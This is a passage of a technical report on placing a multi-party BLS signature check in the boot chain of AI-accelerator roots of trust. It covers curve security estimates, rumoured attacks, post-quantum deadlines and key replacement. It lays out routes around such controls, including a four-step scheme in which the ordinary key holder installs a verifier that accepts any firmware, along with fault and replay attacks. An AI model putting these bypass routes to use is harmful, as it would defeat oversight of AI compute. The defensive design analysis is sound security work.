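Worse, Boneh and colleagues warn that the unpredictable result of pairing such a point may enable forgeries. The risk should be greater with signatures in G2, which Chia uses, because the signature then takes the place of Q in the Miller loop, and the short loop gives a true pairing only if Q is in the right group. With short signatures, the check accounts for about 4% of the verification work, so there is little reason to leave it out.

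The chip must also check that the public key isn't the point at infinity, because the same signature would then be valid for every message. An attacker can't simply send such a key, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the fuses. But several keys could sum to zero, or a fault could clear a key after the hash comparison. In the encryption tests, clearing a secret similarly made one version of the program accept an all-zero key. The chip should therefore test the key again just before the pairing. It can also reject the point at infinity as a signature, since an honest signer would practically never produce it. The subgroup check doesn't reject the point at infinity, because that point belongs to every subgroup.

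If an update supplies both coordinates of the signature and the chip doesn't confirm that y² = x³ + 4 when decoding them, it may compute with a point that isn't on the curve, a case that no security proof for BLS covers.

### More code that nobody can repair

BLS verification needs several routines that ECDSA verification doesn't, including hash-to-curve and the Miller loop, and a mistake in any of them would be permanent in boot ROM.

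Some mistakes would only make the chip reject a valid signature. With ECDSA, the signer could sign the same image again with a new nonce to get a different signature. With BLS, signing again gives the same 48 bytes, so the developers would have to change something in the image, such as a build number, and ask all the approvers to sign the new version. This would be a manageable inconvenience for an international council.

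A mistake that makes the chip accept a forgery is far worse. Finding one requires a test set that includes points outside the subgroup, points off the curve, keys and signatures at infinity, and coordinates that are too large. The draft's appendix of test cases for the subgroup check is still empty.

Manufacturers also have less experience with pairings to draw on. Günther wrote in 2016 that researchers knew less about physical weaknesses in pairings than in ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography, partly because pairings are more complex and partly because there were no agreed standard parameters and algorithms. BLS12-381 has since become the usual choice for BLS signatures, which should make it easier to pool results.

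AI tools can now search for these bugs. *Mjolnir* describes a system of AI agents that looks for vulnerabilities in the firmware and hardware designs of roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan. One flaw it reports let unprivileged callers in Caliptra issue commands reserved for privileged ones, which shows that the code around the cryptography needs as much scrutiny as the arithmetic. A repeated check added as a protection can look like a programming error, so one agent first works out which oddities the designers intended. Manufacturers can run such tools before production, while they can still correct the design, but attackers can run them for as long as the chips remain in use.

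## How long the curve stays secure, and the state of its standards

A boot ROM that checks BLS signatures relies on one curve for as long as the chip is in use. An attacker who can compute the private key x from the public key pk can sign any firmware alone, no matter how many people held shares, because pk = x·g2 fully determines x. Storing only a hash of pk in the fuses doesn't prevent this, because the update includes pk.

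Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about as much computation as trying 2¹²⁸ keys, so losing one bit halves the attacker's work.

### Two places to look for the private key

Given g2 and pk, the attacker can search for x on the curve or use the pairing to move the problem into the degree-12 field. For any point P of G1, e(P, pk) = e(P, g2)^x, so x is also an exponent in that field. Sakemi and colleagues judge a pairing curve by the most efficient attack on either problem.

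The best published method on the curve is Pollard's rho, from 1978. It computes random combinations aH + bD of the starting point H and the public key D until two of them give the same point. In the toy curve's group of seven points, with the private key 5, the combinations 2H + 3D and 5H + D coincide, so 2D = 3H, and dividing by 2 modulo 7 gives D = 5H. In a group of r points, finding a match takes roughly √r tries, which is about 2¹²⁷ for BLS12-381.

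Fields allow a faster approach, called index calculus, because an attacker can break their elements into small factors. Suppose the attacker wants to find x such that 2ˣ = 17 modulo 101, where exponents are taken modulo 100.

1. **Collect relations.** 2⁷ = 128 = 27 = 3³, so three times the exponent of 3 is 7.
2. **Solve them.** The exponent of 3 is 69, because 3 · 69 = 207 = 7 modulo 100.
3. **Connect the target.** 17 · 2 · 3 = 102 = 1, so the exponents of 17, 2 and 3 add up to zero. That of 17 is therefore 100 − 1 − 69 = 30.

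The number field sieve is a much more elaborate version of index calculus for large fields. It represents field elements by algebraic numbers, which also split into small factors. Nobody has published a similar method for points on curves like BLS12-381, where no points work like small primes. The sieve therefore threatens only GT, so designers make the field much larger than the group of points. BLS12-381 has a 4,569-bit field and a 255-bit group.

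### What happened to BN254

Many cryptographic libraries adopted BN254 on the understanding that it offered 128-bit security. Its degree-12 field has 3,039 bits, which looked sufficient because NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key at 128 bits and the number field sieve can be used to attack both.

In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better sieve for such fields, the extended tower number field sieve. It treats the degree-12 field as a tower, for example a degree-3 extension of a degree-4 field, and does part of the work in the smaller field. Another variant of the sieve exploits the special primes of pairing curves, which are given by a short polynomial in a single number. The tower structure and the special primes also help make pairings fast. Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne later estimated that BN curves of this size have about 100 bits of security, so an attack would take about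 2²⁸ times less computation than people had assumed.

According to *Pairing-friendly curves at the 128-bit security level* (Guillevic, 2020), Menezes, Sarkar and Singh analysed the new sieve in 2016 and recommended 384-bit primes, and the cryptocurrency project Zcash chose BLS12-381 on that basis. Barbulescu and Duquesne then refined the model of how much computation the sieve needs and recommended 461 bits. BLS12-381 doesn't meet that minimum, which the international standard for pairing curves, ISO/IEC 15946-5, has included as a guideline since 2022.

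Hardware standards were slower to change. Sakemi and colleagues still list a 256-bit BN curve among those adopted by the Trusted Computing Group, whose specifications govern the security chips in most PCs.

### Why the estimates for BLS12-381 differ

Sakemi and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper, put the security of BLS12-381 at about 126 bits, while Pan and colleagues give 123 bits in their Finesse paper. By the lower figure, an attack would take about one-eighth as much work.

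Nobody can run an attack of this size, so every security estimate comes from a model. The modeller has to predict how often numbers of a certain size will split into small factors, how long the linear algebra will take and which known tricks will work together. The estimate depends on these predictions. In Guillevic's comparison, Barbulescu and Duquesne's method gave 127 bits of security for two BLS curves with primes of 440 and 442 bits, while Guillevic and Singh's gave about 132 for curves of 440 to 448 bits. A gap of three bits is therefore within the range of ordinary disagreement.

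The lack of any security margin is more of a concern. Sakemi and colleagues warn that even a slight improvement in the attack would make BLS12-381 unsuitable for the 128-bit level. They list it as an explicit exception because so many systems use it, and recommend BN462, which has 134-bit security and is more prudent but much slower. Guillevic suggests BLS12-381 for efficiency and primes of 440 to 448 bits for a conservative choice.

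A larger prime makes signature checks slower on a chip. A 446-bit prime fills seven 64-bit words instead of six, so a field multiplication takes 105 word multiplications instead of 78. The Miller loop also grows from 63 doublings to 74. Together, these changes increase the work of checking a signature by a factor of about 1.6, so a check takes about 85 milliseconds instead of 53 on OpenTitan's coprocessor at 100 MHz. A 461-bit prime needs an eighth word and would roughly double the work.

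### Linear algebra becomes 144 times cheaper

The sieve's two most expensive steps are collecting relations and solving the resulting system of equations. *High-Order Galois Automorphisms for TNFS Linear Algebra* (Al Aswad, Pierrot and Thomé, 2026) sped up the solving step by a factor of about 144 for degree-12 fields.

Al Aswad and colleagues use the field's symmetries. Raising an element to the power p multiplies its logarithm by p, and doing this 12 times returns the original element. If the attacker can arrange the small factors in groups of 12 that this operation maps onto one another, one logarithm per group determines the other 11, so the system of equations has a twelfth as many unknowns. The number of passes needed to solve the system and the time each pass takes are both proportional to its size, so solving it becomes 12 · 12 = 144 times faster. Cryptographers already knew how to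 do this for symmetries of order 2, where the saving is a factor of four. Al Aswad and colleagues tested their construction only on examples much smaller than BLS12-381.

The same symmetries speed up relation collection by only a factor of 12, and attackers could already use them there, so the whole attack doesn't become 144 times faster. If relation collection and linear algebra used to take equal time, removing nearly all of the linear algebra halves the total, which reduces security by one bit. An attacker can then shift work between the steps by allowing larger "small" factors. This makes relations easier to find but the system bigger, which is now more manageable. Even so, the total speedup can't exceed a factor of 144, or about 7 bits, so an estimate of 126 bits could fall to 119 at worst.

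The real loss is probably much smaller, and some estimates may already include it. Guillevic quotes Barbulescu and Duquesne as assuming, in their general recommendations, that the attacker can apply all improvements. The September 2026 draft by Sakemi and colleagues came out after the new paper but still gives 126 bits, a figure based on the 2019 estimate. A revised calculation for BLS12-381 would help anyone about to build the curve into a chip.

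### AI-assisted records in factoring

The sieve has also become faster in practice. In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The role of AI was unclear at first, and Hall's *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* reported conflicting accounts. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such records, now says that Lu adapted existing software to graphics processors with the help of AI. On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the help of the company's model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026).

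These results came from faster implementations, not new mathematics. According to *Is RSA broken?*, factoring RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years on up to 2,048 GPUs, using the same basic algorithm that earlier teams had run on CPUs. The site rates the difficulty of factoring a number that size at about 76 bits. An attack on BLS12-381 through its field, at 126 bits, would take 2⁵⁰ times as much work, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ GPU-years. The comparison is rough, but better programming alone would not close a gap that large.

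AI has also found better attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures under 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the AES cipher.

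### Two announcements about different schemes

Two statements from the end of 2026 are easy to confuse. The earlier one, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. It concerns module lattices, which underlie the NIST standards ML-KEM (encryption) and ML-DSA (signatures), and has no bearing on BLS, ECDSA or Schnorr signatures. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on some module-lattice problems, but using it against the two standards would take vastly more computation than the attacks already known. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

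On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them. They described the weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers and not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies still plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

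The best evidence about the affected schemes comes from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. In it, the agency tells organisations to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. The examples quoted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) include EdDSA (the family that contains Ed25519), elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are probably much weaker than people thought. Including pairings fits this reading, because most pairing curves, including BLS12-381, have groups of about that size.

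The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA never approved any of these schemes. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) cites the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who points out that the agency dropped P-256 a decade ago. But *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for older systems, even though it is also outside the approved lists. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. The security expert Bruce Schneier also reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256 is "broken", which to cryptographers means that an attack takes less work than it should. Together these points make a weakness in P-256 likely, but they are much weaker evidence of one in BLS12-381.

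### What the rumoured attack would do to BLS

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, repeats speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3 but does not affect RSA. Nobody has published such an algorithm. The table shows the consequences if it exists and works on every curve, taking N as the size of the group. A curve's security is the lowest figure that applies to it.

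| Curve | Group size (bits) | Attack through the field (bits) | Attack on the curve, published methods (bits) | Attack on the curve, if the rumour is true (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 254 | about 100 | 127 | 85 |
| BLS12-381 | 255 | 123 to 126 | 127 | 85 |
| BLS12-446 | 299 | about 132 | 149 | 100 |
| BN462 | 462 | 134 | 231 | 154 |
| Ed25519 | 253 | none | 126 | 84 |
| P-256 | 256 | none | 128 | 85 |
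| P-384 | 384 | none | 192 | 128 |

BLS12-381 would be no less secure than P-256 or Ed25519, but Caliptra's P-384 would still have 128 bits of security. A larger BLS curve would help only a little. BN462, which designers usually reject as slow, would keep its 134 bits because its group is as large as its prime.

BLS12-381 could also escape the attack. If the cost of the attack depends on the size of the coordinates and not on the number of points in the group, then N is 381 and a third of it is 127. The int08h article asks what the attacker needs besides the public key. If the attacker needs a large table computed once for P-256, they would have to compute another for BLS12-381. If they need many signatures from one device, a council that signs a few updates a year would provide very few.

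Cook guesses that an attack at 85 bits would cost about $100 million, with other estimates between $10 million and $1 billion. Hardly any website is worth that much to an attacker, but a firmware key for a whole generation of AI accelerators might be, at least to a state. Threshold signing doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker has to break only one public key. If the chip instead held nine separate keys and required signatures from five, the attacker would have to break five keys. That would multiply the cost by at most five, and possibly by less, because attacks on the same curve can share work.

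### Quantum computers and the official deadlines

A large quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would break BLS, ECDSA and Schnorr signatures. For a public key D = dG, adding d to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the point aG + bD unchanged. A quantum computer can evaluate this expression for all values of a and b in superposition, then use a quantum Fourier transform to find the repeating pattern, which reveals d. The work grows so slowly with the size of the numbers that a larger curve would offer little protection. Shor's algorithm also works in the degree-12 field and against RSA.

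No existing quantum computer is close to breaking the curve. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware, and cites a 2025 estimate that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take fewer than a million imperfect qubits. Signatures also carry less risk than encryption in the meantime, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them in 15 years, while a forged firmware signature is useful only as long as some chips accept the key. If a chip's ROM accepts the key for 20 years, an attacker has those 20 years to forge a signature.

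*Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST published the final version of its transition report, IR 8547, in October 2026. It deprecates RSA and conventional elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, regardless of when a quantum computer able to break them arrives. The dates bind US federal systems, and private buyers often follow them. BLS would face an additional obstacle because NIST has never standardised it.

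The rules for US national-security systems are stricter, and a chip that checks only BLS signatures wouldn't meet them. For signing firmware, the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite allows ML-DSA and two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, and the NSA expects vendors to use only these by 2030. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for these systems must generally comply with CNSA 2.0 even earlier, from 1 January 2027.

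### What the replacements cost to verify

Verifying a hash-based signature consists almost entirely of computing hashes, which every boot ROM already does. Saarinen's small accelerator takes about 180,000 cycles to verify a signature made with SLH-DSA, NIST's main hash-based standard, at the fastest-verifying settings. At 100 MHz that is 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 4.2 for ECDSA and an estimated 53 for BLS on OpenTitan's coprocessor. The NSA's suite leaves out SLH-DSA but includes LMS and XMSS, which are verified in a similar way. Their drawback is that the signer must use a new one-time key for each signature, because reusing one can allow forgeries.

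ML-DSA has no such restriction and produces shorter signatures than SLH-DSA, but it requires more circuitry. Besides hashing, the verifier multiplies polynomials with small coefficients, a task poorly suited to a big-number unit. This is why lowRISC plans to double the size of OpenTitan's coprocessor.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | One signature (bytes) | Approval by five signers (bytes of signatures) |
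|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, keys in G2 | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 23,135 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 39,280 |

Al Aswad and colleagues write that pairing-based cryptography has no good quantum-resistant equivalent yet. Hash-based signatures can't be added together, and most published threshold versions of lattice signatures need several rounds of messages. A council would therefore probably go back to separate signatures, which its members can still make offline in one step. The chip could check five SLH-DSA signatures in about 9 milliseconds on an accelerator like Saarinen's, a sixth of the time one BLS check takes on OpenTitan's coprocessor. The five signatures total 39 KB, which is small next to most firmware images but could be awkward for a root of trust with little memory.

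### Drafts and submissions

Both main documents for BLS signatures are still drafts. Boneh and colleagues issued version 07 of the signature draft on 6 July 2026, and it expires on 7 January 2027. Version 14 of Sakemi and colleagues' curve draft followed in September and expires on 11 March 2027. Expiry is routine because internet drafts last six months and their editors normally replace them. Both come from a research group and are intended as "informational" documents, so they wouldn't be formal internet standards even if published as RFCs.

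Changes between versions of the signature draft can break compatibility. Versions before number 4 derived a different private key from the same secret seed, and the current version explains how to reproduce the old behaviour. That change affected only signers, but a similar change to the verification procedure would make any chip with the old procedure in ROM permanently incompatible. Hash-to-curve is safer because its specification, RFC 9380, is final. The witness method is the least settled part, since Sakemi and colleagues define encodings for points and multipliers but not for elements of the degree-12 field.

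So far, tBLS has appeared in NIST's call for threshold schemes only as the January 2026 preview. NIST is gathering schemes for public study and doesn't promise to standardize any of them. It also intends to disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, so it has little reason to standardize tBLS quickly.

### Planning for a chip's lifetime

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a hardware change decided on now would reach all the leading AI accelerators between late 2027 and late 2030, so some of the chips would still be in use when NIST's 2030 date passes. Chips with a working life of 20 years would still be in use more than a decade after the 2035 date.

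A manufacturer that still wants BLS can leave room for a larger curve. The MIT chip's 384-bit registers are just large enough for BLS12-381, and a 446-bit prime would require a new circuit. On OpenTitan's coprocessor, a number fits in two registers whether the curve is BLS12-381, BLS12-446 or BN462, so only the program and the stored constants would have to change. A general unit is therefore a better choice than a circuit built around one prime, provided the program isn't fixed in ROM. Extra memory and a generous time limit for the check would also make a later change easier.

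No choice of curve protects against a quantum computer, so the chip also needs a quantum-resistant check. OpenTitan's ROM already checks a quantum-resistant signature alongside the ECDSA one by default, so a forger has to break both schemes. If the manufacturer alone holds the quantum-resistant key, it gains sole control of the firmware once BLS is broken, which is what the council was meant to prevent. Each council member would therefore need its own ML-DSA or hash-based key, and the chip would have to count those signatures too. The BLS check would then protect only against a flaw in the newer schemes, and five ECDSA signatures on P-384 could do the same without a pairing.

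## Where in the boot sequence to put the pairing check

A manufacturer that supports BLS still has to decide which program on the chip runs the pairing check, and when. Each program checks the next at start-up, so anyone who can replace an early program can remove its checks. A council's approval is therefore binding only if nobody else can change the pairing code or anything that runs before it.

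The table compares four options. An ordinary key here means the manufacturer's own ECDSA or RSA key.

| Where the check happens | When the pairing runs | What the chip needs | Who could bypass the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | every start | pairing code in ROM | nobody after manufacture, if the ROM has no bugs |
| Separate verifier program | every start | updatable memory for the verifier | the holder of the ordinary key |
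| At installation | once per update | protected memory for one hash | anyone who can write to that memory |
| Larger processor, with a witness | every start or once per update | code for a shorter pairing check | depends on where the shorter check happens |

### In the boot ROM

If the pairing code is in ROM, the council has to trust only the designers who wrote the ROM and the factory that burned the hash of the council's key into the fuses. Both finish their work before anyone uses the chip.

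Sometimes the ROM that checks the signature relies on other code to read the fuses. In one configuration of Caliptra, a companion controller reads the key hash and minimum version numbers and passes them to Caliptra, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*. If the controller passed on the wrong hash, Caliptra would accept the wrong key, so auditors have to examine the controller's ROM too.

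The ROM needs to check only the first piece of updatable firmware. In Caliptra, that firmware then checks a signed manifest, which lists the hashes of the accelerator's other programs. A council that controls the first piece can program it to require council approval for the rest, but if the council controls only a later piece, it depends on whoever signs the earlier ones.

The pairing would run only when the ROM validates firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's ROM does this after power-on and at each update, but not after a warm reset, when the memory keeps its contents. After power-on, the ROM also tests its cryptographic algorithms on examples with known answers. A similar test for BLS could take as long as the signature check, which would double the time BLS adds to boot after power-on.

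Getting BLS into Caliptra's ROM would be difficult for other reasons. CHIPS Alliance (2025) intends chip makers to adopt the reference code without modification, so a manufacturer would have to persuade the whole project to add BLS. Caliptra's threat model also assumes that an algorithm provides no security unless NIST has approved it and it offers at least 128 bits of strength, and BLS on BLS12-381 meets neither condition.

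### A verifier that someone can replace

The manufacturer can leave the ROM as it is and put the pairing code in a small verifier program. The ROM checks an ordinary signature on the verifier, and the verifier checks the council's BLS signature on the main firmware. Engineers can then repair the pairing code or move to a larger curve after the chip is sold.

But this also lets the holder of the ordinary key bypass the council:

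1. The key holder, or a thief who has the key, writes a verifier that accepts any firmware.
2. They sign it with the ordinary key and give it a higher version number than the current one.
3. The ROM finds a valid signature and runs the new verifier.
4. The new verifier starts firmware that the council has never seen.

A 5-of-9 rule has become a rule that one party can satisfy alone, without attacking BLS at all.

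OpenTitan's boot sequence would have this weakness. Its ROM starts a program called ROM_EXT, which checks and starts the owner's firmware. Only the "Silicon Creator", the party that set up the chip at manufacture, can sign ROM_EXT, and the current owner can't change it. A BLS check in ROM_EXT would therefore bind a data-centre operator but not the Silicon Creator. That may be enough for a council that trusts the manufacturer, but not for rival states that don't trust it.

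One fix is to burn the verifier's hash into fuses and have the ROM check the verifier against it at each boot. This takes 384 fuse bits with SHA-384. The verifier becomes as permanent as the ROM, but the manufacturer can choose it after testing it on finished chips.

Another repair is to require council approval for each new verifier. The chip keeps the current verifier's hash in protected memory, and the current verifier changes it only after checking a BLS signature on the new verifier. A faulty verifier that rejected every signature could never approve a replacement, so the chip would need a second approved copy. Both repairs require a ROM that compares the hash, so most designs would need new silicon.

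The council can also hold the ordinary key jointly, using threshold ECDSA. Signing takes several rounds of messages, but the members need to sign only when the verifier changes, perhaps once in several years. They can approve routine updates with BLS. The ROM checks a normal ECDSA signature, so its code doesn't have to change, though the factory must install the council's key.

Caliptra suits joint control because it requires signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. If the council takes the owner's place, neither it nor the vendor can install firmware alone. Someone must first burn the hash of the council's key into the owner fuses, because Caliptra accepts any owner key while those fuses are empty. Caliptra also requires a quantum-resistant signature from each party. One trustee could hold the council's quantum-resistant key, since that key can't approve firmware without the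 jointly held ECDSA key, but if ECDSA were broken, that trustee could approve firmware for the council alone.

Inspectors may still be able to detect a bad verifier even if nobody can prevent one. Caliptra's ROM records a hash of the first firmware before running it and includes the hash in a signed certificate, so the firmware can't hide which firmware the chip started. However, the vendor certifies the chip's identity, so a dishonest vendor could certify a fake device that reports the approved hash.

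### Checking once, at installation

A chip that checks its firmware at every start repeats the same pairing with the same inputs until the next update. It can avoid this by remembering the hash of the approved image:

1. The boot code hashes the image and compares the result with the approved hash in protected memory.
2. If they match, it accepts the image without a pairing.
3. If they differ, it checks the image's BLS signature and version number. If both are acceptable, it stores the new hash and version.
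4. It locks the protected memory until the next reset, then starts the image.

Each time it starts, OpenTitan compares its identity certificates with stored copies and generates new ones only if the measured software or settings have changed. Its ownership transfer design also lets the chip discard some large quantum-resistant signatures after verifying them.

The code that writes the hash needs the same protection as the pairing code. If the ordinary key holder can replace the hash-writing code, a malicious version has to run only once to approve an image, and the genuine boot code will then accept that image at every start.

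The stored hash is easiest to protect in on-chip flash memory, where the boot code can block writes by later programs. Chips made in the most advanced processes usually have no flash, so an AI accelerator would probably keep the hash in a separate memory chip. To detect changes, the boot code can add an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. The verifying chip must then hold that key, which could leak through the chip's power use. The key should be different on each chip, so that extracting it from one doesn't compromise the others.

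A tag doesn't prevent replay, because an attacker with access to the memory chip can copy the current image, hash and tag, then put all three back after the next update. The booting chip can detect this only if it keeps the minimum version number in storage the attacker can't reset, such as fuses.

Fuses limit how often the minimum firmware version can rise. Caliptra has 128 fuse bits for this purpose. At one bit per increase and four increases a year, they last 32 years. Wagner, Oberhansl and Schink (2022), in *To Be, or Not to Be Stateful*, allowed for as many as 29,200 updates over a chip's 40-year life. A manufacturer that expects frequent updates would have to reserve increases for when an older version is dangerous or breaks current rules. On-chip flash removes this limit because the chip can rewrite the version number at every update.

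The boot code should raise the minimum only after the new image has started successfully. Otherwise a faulty update could leave the chip with no firmware it can run.

Existing chips also have ways to weaken rollback protection, and the council would need to control them. An OpenTitan owner can use a signed configuration to reset the minimum version for the owner's firmware. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off version checks.

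Checking only at installation has two security disadvantages. An attacker who causes one successful fault during the check can get a bad image approved permanently, whereas with a check at every start they have to succeed each time. Revoking a signing key also doesn't remove approvals the chip has already stored, so the boot code would have to record which key approved the image and repeat the check if someone revokes that key.

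### Help from a larger processor

A server's main processor can check a BLS signature in about a millisecond, roughly a thousand times faster than software on Caliptra's small processor. But if the root of trust accepted the result without checking it, anyone who controlled the main processor could approve any firmware.

The larger processor can supply the witness that replaces most of the final exponentiation without the root of trust having to trust it, because a false witness only causes a rejection. At 400 MHz, the witness would shorten the check from about 1.3 to 0.8 seconds in software, and from 14 to 9 milliseconds on a unit like MIT's. The larger processor could also supply the two square roots needed to hash the firmware to the curve, and the root of trust would check them by squaring them. That would save about 1,200 of the remaining 14,100 multiplications.

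The rest of the pairing still has to run on the root of trust. A short proof that the whole pairing is correct wouldn't help, because verifying the shortest general-purpose proofs also requires pairings.

The developer can compute the witness and send it with the update, so the larger processor doesn't have to be in the server. This is simpler than adding a helper to every machine, and it works whether the pairing check runs in ROM, in a verifier or at installation.

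### Adding the check to existing chips

Wagner and colleagues point out that the signer of each boot stage can use a different signature scheme. A firmware update can therefore add a BLS check to a later stage even if the ROM supports only ECDSA or RSA.

On an OpenTitan chip, the Silicon Creator could add the pairing check to ROM_EXT, or the owner could add it to the first program they control. The big-number coprocessor in the first production chip has too little memory for a pairing, so the main processor would have to compute it in software. That might take 5 seconds at 100 MHz, which is acceptable once per update but too slow for many devices to do at every start.

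On a Caliptra chip, a good place for the pairing check is the firmware that checks the manifest for the rest of the accelerator. One BLS signature on the manifest would cover all the programs it lists, and Caliptra has a hardware signal that can keep each processor from running until its program passes. The companion controller is easier to customise, since CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lets chip makers add their own drivers. But Caliptra starts the controller's firmware, so whoever signs Caliptra's firmware could bypass a check in the controller.

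Nvidia publishes less, but the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. The FSP starts from ROM. The server's driver then sends it the location of the next program, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a 3,072-bit RSA signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that program, which verifies and loads the accelerator's main management firmware.

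Without making new silicon, Nvidia could add a BLS check to the program that loads the management firmware. Only Nvidia could do this, because secure boot runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Nvidia could also remove the check later by signing a version without it.

Some boards have another root of trust outside the accelerator. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, it comes before the FSP in the H100's chain of trust. A BLS check might be easier to add there, but CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip's detection by tampering with its connection to memory.

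An operator who objects to the council can also refuse any update that adds a check, because the older firmware still has a valid signature. Once the operator has installed the update, a higher minimum version can prevent a return to the old firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that systems using its Secure AI feature with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier, but it does not state whether the hardware enforces this.

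A firmware update is therefore enough if the manufacturer and operators cooperate with the council. To bind a manufacturer that won't cooperate, the council must either control the ordinary key or have new chips that check for its approval from the first boot stage.

### A server with eight accelerators

Suppose a server has eight accelerators, each with a Caliptra-type root of trust running at 400 MHz, and all eight check their firmware at the same time. Each chip has to do its own check so that it doesn't depend on another device's result. The table shows the estimated time that BLS adds, without a witness or a self-test.

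| Where the check happens | Pairing method | Added to each power-on | Added to each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | software | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Boot ROM | unit like MIT's | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| At installation | software | under 0.1 ms | 1.3 s |
| At installation | unit like MIT's | under 0.1 ms | 14 ms |

If an update includes a restart, the check's 1.3 seconds in software or 14 milliseconds in hardware count only once. If the server started its accelerators one after another, the checks would add a total of about 10 seconds in software or 0.11 seconds in hardware.

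The small RISC-V board that Saiki and colleagues tested took 9.9 seconds to start, including 5.8 seconds of signature checks and hashing. A server with eight accelerators usually takes several minutes because it has far more memory and many more devices to prepare. 1.3 seconds would be about 0.4% of a five-minute start.

With 12 routine restarts a year and four updates that each include another restart, software pairings in ROM would add about 20 seconds a year. Checking only at installation would reduce this to 5 seconds, but neither delay matters much to a data centre.

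A check at every start is therefore practical even in software, unless the accelerator has to respond within a fixed time after power-on. Caliptra normally starts in less than 200 milliseconds, so adding a 1.3-second pairing could make it miss a deadline it now meets. Checking at installation avoids this delay at normal starts without a pairing unit of more than 100 kGE, but the start after an update would still take longer.

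### Replacing the council's key

A threshold council can change its members without changing its public key. It needs a new public key if thieves obtain enough shares, if the curve becomes too weak, or if the members use separate keys and one of them leaves.

In Caliptra, replacement vendor keys are chosen in advance. A council could likewise generate four BLS keys before manufacture and keep three in reserve. But an attack on the curve would threaten all four, so at least one reserve key should use a different scheme that the chip also supports.

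OpenTitan's ownership design instead lets the owner introduce keys created after the chip was made. In one of its update modes, the chip accepts a new configuration at any time if the same owner has signed it and its version number is higher. A council could similarly use its old key to sign a message containing the new key and a sequence number, and that one signature would work on every chip.

Other OpenTitan commands include a random 64-bit number from the individual chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old command. This is impractical for council members with offline keys, because they would have to sign separately for every chip.

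A chip in storage may miss a key replacement. If the council has moved from key 5 to key 7, a chip that holds only key 5 must first accept key 6 and then use it to verify key 7. The developer must therefore keep every replacement message, and the chip needs one additional BLS check for each key it missed.

An attacker who already has the old key can sign their own replacement and lock the council out. To prevent this, the council can keep a separate recovery key only for replacing the signing key. OpenTitan similarly separates the owner key, which authorises the configuration, from the application keys, which sign firmware. It suggests keeping the owner key offline and requiring several people together to use it.

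The recovery key doesn't have to use BLS. The council would rarely need it, so the members could tolerate several rounds of messages, or make separate quantum-resistant signatures for the chip to count. The fuses would hold the hash of the recovery key or keys, and the BLS key would be in protected memory, where the council could replace it.

The chip should test a new key before deleting the old one. When an OpenTitan owner changes keys through the full update procedure, the chip first tries to start firmware signed under the new configuration. If that fails, it returns to the old configuration. But if thieves have the old key, the council should limit this fallback to firmware already on the chip, so the thieves can't install their own during the trial.
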